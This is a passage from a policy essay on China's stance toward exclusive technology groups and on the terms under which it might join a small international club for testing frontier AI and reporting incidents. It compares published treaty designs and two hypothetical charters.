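A small club can also give China a veto. China has one in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has used it against India. If China wants to block unwelcome rules, it therefore has no particular reason to prefer the United Nations to a club of six in which every founder must agree. If anything, a lone Chinese objection would attract less criticism at the United Nations, where other governments often share the blame for a deadlock, but China would have more influence over the text in the club.

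Chip controls are the third interest, and probably the strongest. They affect Chinese companies directly, and Chinese diplomats have complained about them at almost every stage of this history. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think new curbs could test China's improved relations with Washington. Yet Beijing can keep quiet about them. AsiaOne pointed out that China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls.

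If China's main concern were chips, it would have a strong reason to join a club that guaranteed its supply, and much less reason to care whether the club also supplied Indonesia. Under its stated principle, however, China should object to a club that excluded other countries even if China were a member. Its response to an agreement that gave it chips and denied them to others would therefore be very informative about which motive matters more.

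None of this proves that the stance is insincere. The Netherlands, a small trading country, benefits from international law, and few people conclude from this that Dutch governments do not believe in it. A country harmed by a practice has a reason to oppose it and a good chance of noticing what is wrong with it. Chinese officials may believe that closed technology groups are unjust partly because such groups have hurt China.

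Only cases where opposing exclusive blocs works against China's interests can show whether it would hold the principle without benefiting from it, and there are few of these. One is China's acceptance that it could be defeated in its own organization, although it risks little while most members depend on China more than it depends on them. Another might be that its spokespeople kept objecting after the H200 concession, but this required no real sacrifice.

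Sincerity also matters less for prediction than one might expect, because a government can keep an insincere position for decades if the interest behind it lasts, and can abandon a sincere one under enough pressure. It is more useful for anyone planning an AI agreement to ask which of China's interests a founding seat would change. A seat would give China influence over the rules and might give it chips, but would not reduce its need for friendly votes in the General Assembly. These interests alone suggest that China would want the seat and also something it could show the countries left outside.

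Those interests could change. If Chinese companies came to lead in advanced chips, China would gain less from demanding open access and more from deciding who could buy. Its licences for rare earths show that it is willing to use its control over supply when it has it. Predictions based on the record since 2022 therefore call for caution, because China was short of the best chips throughout that period.

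### The predictions against the record

An observation helps decide between the views only if at least one view made it less likely. The table applies this test to eight situations, the last of which has not happened.

| Situation | Fixed principle | Bargaining position | Conditional principle | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens chip controls | Protest | Protest | Protest | Protest |
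| China hosts a conference with foreign guests | Milder tone possible | Milder tone | Milder tone possible | Milder tone |
| China designs its own organization | Open to all | Open to all, to attract members | Open to all | Open to all |
| A small group invites China to discuss AI risk | Refuse, or demand that it open | Accept | Accept | Accepted, at Bletchley and with Washington |
| An established supplier group offers a seat | Refuse | Accept | Accept if it prevents misuse | Joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
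| A group leaves China out but withholds nothing | Protest | Protest, or ask for a seat | Little or no protest | No known official protest over the network of safety institutes |
| Washington eases one chip restriction | No change | Softer language | No change while others remain | No clear change |
| A club with China inside withholds AI from others | Refuse | Accept for a good enough price | Refuse, except for dangerous technology | Not yet tested |

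The first three rows fit all the views, though they include some of the most cited evidence, such as four years of protests against chip controls and the open membership of China's new organization. A government that sincerely opposed exclusive groups would have done these things, and so would one seeking leverage or votes. The phrase's absence from the Shanghai texts also fits all the views, because even a government with a fixed principle may leave the phrase out to avoid embarrassing its guests.

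The next two rows are strong evidence against a fixed principle, at least one that covers every closed group. Its defenders can reply that a conversation between two governments is not a "group", and that nuclear weapons are a special case. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but a principle with both exceptions permits most of the small arrangements anyone has proposed for AI risk, which makes it hard to distinguish from a conditional one.

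The row on groups that withhold nothing slightly favors the conditional view. If China mainly resented exclusion, it would probably have at least complained formally about the testing network, although silence is weak evidence. Mao's reply to the San Francisco Declaration is evidence against the conditional view, unless Beijing expected export restrictions to follow. That is plausible, but it is an assumption that saves the view from contrary evidence, and defenders of the bargaining view need a similar one when they say that the H200 was too small an offer.

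The H200 dispute is weak evidence against the bargaining view, and would be stronger evidence if the concession had been larger. A better test would come if controls were lifted and Chinese companies could freely buy the newest chips while Pax Silica continued. The bargaining view would look much stronger if officials then stopped complaining about small circles. Continued complaints about controls on other countries would be good evidence of a principle, because the controls would no longer affect China.

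Only the last row clearly distinguishes the bargaining view from the conditional one, and the exception for dangerous technology complicates even that case. If China agreed to keep a virus-design model from other governments, it could be acting on either view. But an agreement to keep ordinary AI chips from them, while China received its own, would be hard to reconcile with the conditional principle.

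## What a risk-focused club would need for China to join

A *risk-focused club* would be a small group of states working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI rather than to win a technological or commercial contest. Chinese experts and several Western authors have proposed such clubs, some of which would suit China much better than others.

### What Chinese experts propose

Yao and colleagues criticized American technological "small circles" in their July 2026 Fudan University report, but they also described how a small arrangement might work. They advise governments to lower their expectations, because countries with different industries and social preferences won't agree on one demanding global framework any time soon. They suggest starting with "reciprocal negative constraints", in which each side promises not to do something, such as attack another country's networks with AI, and keeps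 the promise as long as the other side does.

The "core governance circle" would grow out of pilot projects, each covering a single use of AI. Governments would copy the successful ones elsewhere. It isn't clear whether the circle is a group of states or a set of tested rules, and Yao and colleagues do not say who would belong to it.

Yao and colleagues call a related idea "interface-type cooperation". Rivals that cannot merge their rules could still agree on data formats, testing tools and ways for their systems to connect. For example, if American and Chinese testers used the same test of whether a model can help design a virus, they could compare results without either government changing its laws. This is the "small cooperation" that Yao and colleagues hope will lead to larger mechanisms.

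Yao and colleagues also want better ways to trace breaches of their red lines, such as AI attacks on power grids or satellites, and to establish who was responsible. They think this would deter governments from crossing the lines, but they do not say what the penalty would be.

Yao and colleagues can seem inconsistent about small groups. They write that exclusive "minilateral" schemes cannot deal adequately with cross-border risks, but they also recommend minilateral groups as an "agile supplement" to the United Nations, because a few members with similar interests can agree more easily. Their examples are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the G20, all of which include China. An American official could give the same reason for Pax Silica, so their distinction has to depend on whether a group is exclusive.

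Yao is secretary general of the centre on global AI governance at Fudan, a state university. Officials may well have heard these recommendations, but they come from academics and are not government policy. None of the three paths that Yao and colleagues set out for China itself involves founding a core circle. The paths are infrastructure projects, work through multilateral bodies, and safety cooperation, partly with developing countries.

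Other Chinese experts would start with the United Nations. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach") (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a draft from Tsinghua University and the technology company Alibaba, calls for an open dialogue within the UN framework as the "basis and precondition" for bilateral talks and cooperation. The UN has since set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, so governments have arguably met this condition, although they still lack the broad consensus that Gu, Liu and colleagues hoped for.

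The Fudan idea has a Western counterpart in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which says that coalitions on AI have to grow outward from a core "in concentric circles". The paper argues that no wider consensus on limits for military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

### Three designs that include China

The most complete design is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The treaty would make the United States and China the first two members of an executive council that decides by consensus,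 giving each a veto.

Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They would keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit the political will for this does not exist and suggest building up to it from transparency measures.

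In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) is mainly interested in how a limit on training might end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement imposing one, and recommends that a new organization spend a fixed period working out when members could safely relax it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months to give members time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building a large data centre.

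OpenAI's executives have proposed something looser. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in May 2026 that OpenAI would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Sam Altman, the chief executive, called for a "US-led international forum". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules".

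| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | OpenAI's executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China lead; the aim is to include every country | NATO countries and China | The United States leads; China is a member |
| Obligations | Limits on training and research; monitored chips | A limit on training, relaxed in stages | Common standards |
| Outsiders | Lose access to AI chips; may face sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Face pressure to sign | Access depends on taking part |
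| Link to the UN | Members can appeal to the Security Council | Violations could reach the Security Council | One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reports to the UN |

These proposals are unusual because they include China. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI together while chip restrictions kept China from competing at the cutting edge. China could still take part in arms-control-style monitoring, but only as a rival to the partnership.

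### The terms that matter

China's statements and conduct suggest seven terms for a club it could join and defend in public.

China would need to be a founder. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group long after others had written the rules, but it now has some of the leading AI companies and much less reason to accept a finished text. Scher and colleagues handle this well by giving China a veto from the first day. A club of China and the NATO countries would be awkward because the other 32 members would all be allies of one another. Beijing would also find it hard to accept a "US-led" club, and *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026) adds a "democratic vision for AI", which Chinese officials could easily call an ideological line.

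The club should focus on severe risks that all its members face, not on market share. Loss of control and engineered viruses qualify because they could harm the country whose company caused them as well as everyone else. Disinformation is on the Fudan list of cross-border risks, but the club should probably leave it out, because governments disagree on what it is and discussing it would quickly raise the issue of Chinese censorship.

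The rules should bind members before they bind anyone else. A state that limits its own companies can much more credibly deny that it wants to hold others back. Finke's notice period shows how easily a risk agreement can also come to protect the members' lead, even when there are good reasons for the rule.

Entry should depend on published criteria. It would be better to let any state join and give the heaviest duties to those with the most powerful models. Admitting only countries whose companies train very powerful models would sort countries by strength, which China's 2023 Initiative rejects. Members might still have to meet security standards before seeing the most sensitive tests.

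The club should also benefit countries outside it. Yao and colleagues want richer countries to help developing ones assess AI systems and to pass on threat warnings promptly. Similarly, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) includes a plan that combines a common framework for evaluating frontier models with fairer access to AI. These benefits would help China answer governments that accused it of joining a cartel.

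The club should also report to the United Nations. An annual account to the Global Dialogue would probably be enough, as it would for China's talks with Washington. But Washington would almost certainly refuse a requirement that the UN approve each decision.

Finally, the club should be separate from chip controls. Members would not use it to deny chips to outsiders, and China would not make its membership depend on getting more chips. Dropping that demand would be a real concession by China, but Xi already asked Trump to coordinate on safety while the controls were in force.

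Of these seven terms, China would probably find it hardest to give way on founding status and on keeping new chip restrictions out of the club. Open entry and benefits for outsiders would matter more for its standing with developing countries, and it may have some room to bargain over both. None of the three published designs meets all seven, although Scher and colleagues' early transparency measures come fairly close.

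### Two draft charters

Suppose five governments, including those of China and the United States, are choosing between two charters. The *testing charter* has five main rules:

1. Before releasing a very powerful model or using it widely in-house, a developer in a member country tests whether it can help make a biological weapon, attack a power grid or escape human control.
2. Members report serious AI incidents to one another within 72 hours and warn any other affected country at the same time.
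3. Any state can join by accepting these duties.
4. Members publish their test methods, except for details that would help an attacker, and train testers from other countries.
5. The group reports to the UN's Global Dialogue every year.

The *denial charter* has the same founders, and its stated purpose is to prevent misuse. Members agree not to sell outsiders advanced chips or give them the weights of frontier models (the numbers needed to run a copy). They trade chips and weights freely among themselves, admit new members only by unanimous vote, and report to the Security Council every year.

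| | Testing charter | Denial charter |
|---|---|---|
| China is a founder | Yes | Yes |
| Covers only severe shared risks | Yes | In its stated purpose, but most uses of chips are harmless |
| Binds members first | Yes | Only their exports, not their own AI |
| Published entry criteria | Yes | No |
| Benefits for non-members | Warnings, methods and training | Possibly less misuse of AI |
| Reports to the UN | Yes | Yes |
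| Separate from chip controls | Yes | No |
| Obstruction reading | No objection | Objection |
| Closed-membership reading | No objection once others can join | Objection |
| UN-only reading | Objection | Objection |

The denial charter fully meets two of the seven terms, and its report to the Security Council doesn't help a country that can't buy chips. The testing charter meets all seven. It would be ruled out only if China's position is read as accepting nothing outside the UN, and that reading would also rule out China's own AI organization.

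The denial charter would also hurt Chinese companies. Yao and colleagues report that by February 2026 Alibaba had released more than 400 open models in its Qwen series, and that developers had downloaded them over a billion times. A Ugandan team built a model for 31 local languages on Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme used Qwen for a model of Southeast Asian languages. A Malaysian company runs its services on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. China would have to stop supplying these users with its most advanced products and would lose some of its best evidence that it shares AI with developing countries.

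For these reasons, China might refuse the denial charter even if its opposition to small circles were only a bargaining position. Refusal would therefore be weak evidence that the opposition is principled, though acceptance would still be strong evidence that it isn't.

The testing charter could also restrict outsiders. If a test showed that a new Qwen model could guide someone through making a virus, Alibaba would presumably have to hold it back, and the team in Uganda would not get it. The founders could limit this effect by requiring the company to release a safer version where possible. They would also need to avoid banning imports of models that had not passed the club's tests, because a ban would turn a pledge about their own conduct into a trade barrier.

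### Obstacles, and what could be said in reply

*Washington may not want new rules.* The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI. It has eased its limits on selling China the H200 chip, but it added other chip controls in November 2026. The testing charter doesn't require worldwide rules or an end to those controls, and the United States has already agreed to an incident channel with China. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, argued before the September dialogue that the two governments needed to talk seriously about losing control of frontier models, despite their lack of trust.

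American companies could still object that they would follow the rules while Chinese companies cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that states might not limit themselves unless they can check that others are doing the same. The objection is serious for a limit on training, where a secret violation could put the cheater ahead. It is weaker for testing, because an honest company loses some time and money but still learns whether its own model is dangerous.

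If China demanded advanced chips in return for joining, the club would probably fail. The best reply is to keep negotiations over chips separate from those over membership, and let Chinese diplomats keep protesting about chips elsewhere. Beijing might not agree, especially if trade officials remained in charge of both.

Both capitals also face a practical problem. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the agencies that can test frontier models lack authority, while those with authority can't test them. No single American institution clearly controls evaluation or release decisions, and in China responsibility is spread across many ministries and security bodies. China now has a possible partner for joint testing in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment traces to a small group of scientists who became interested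 in AI safety in the late 2010s. The association could compare test methods, but a more powerful body would have to stop a release.

*Beijing may not want inspectors.* Foreign experts in a Chinese data centre could learn how a company trains its models and which American chips it has obtained despite US export controls. China has accepted intrusive inspection in principle. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997, lets one member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. But no member has ever demanded one, so China's acceptance of them is untested.

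To make challenge inspections tolerable, Scher and colleagues would let the inspected country approve the inspectors, allow inspectors to pass on only relevant information, and limit each country to 20 inspections a year. The executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection of itself, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty it takes three-quarters of the council to stop one. The veto would reassure Beijing, but it would also make inspections much less useful.

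Remote monitoring might help. The proposal for an allied partnership mentions cryptographic methods that could show whether a company was following a rule without revealing its secrets. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a determined government might spend billions of dollars to evade checks, and a method would have to withstand such an effort before either side relied on it. The club would therefore do better to begin with testing and incident reports, which can do some good with little inspection, and leave limits on training until the checks are better.

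*Other countries may resent the club.* The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as starting to agree on catastrophic risks, while India and many developing countries care more about who can use frontier models. A club that discussed only catastrophic risks would not address that concern about access. The testing charter offers outsiders warnings and training but no computing power, and they could reasonably object to that.

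Outsiders may also want a say in the tests. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. It also recommends a General Assembly process on verification. The founders could reserve places for such states from the start, though this would slow decisions. They would also need to give later members a vote on changing the tests, since a country that built its first frontier model in 2030 would otherwise have to follow rules written entirely by its competitors.
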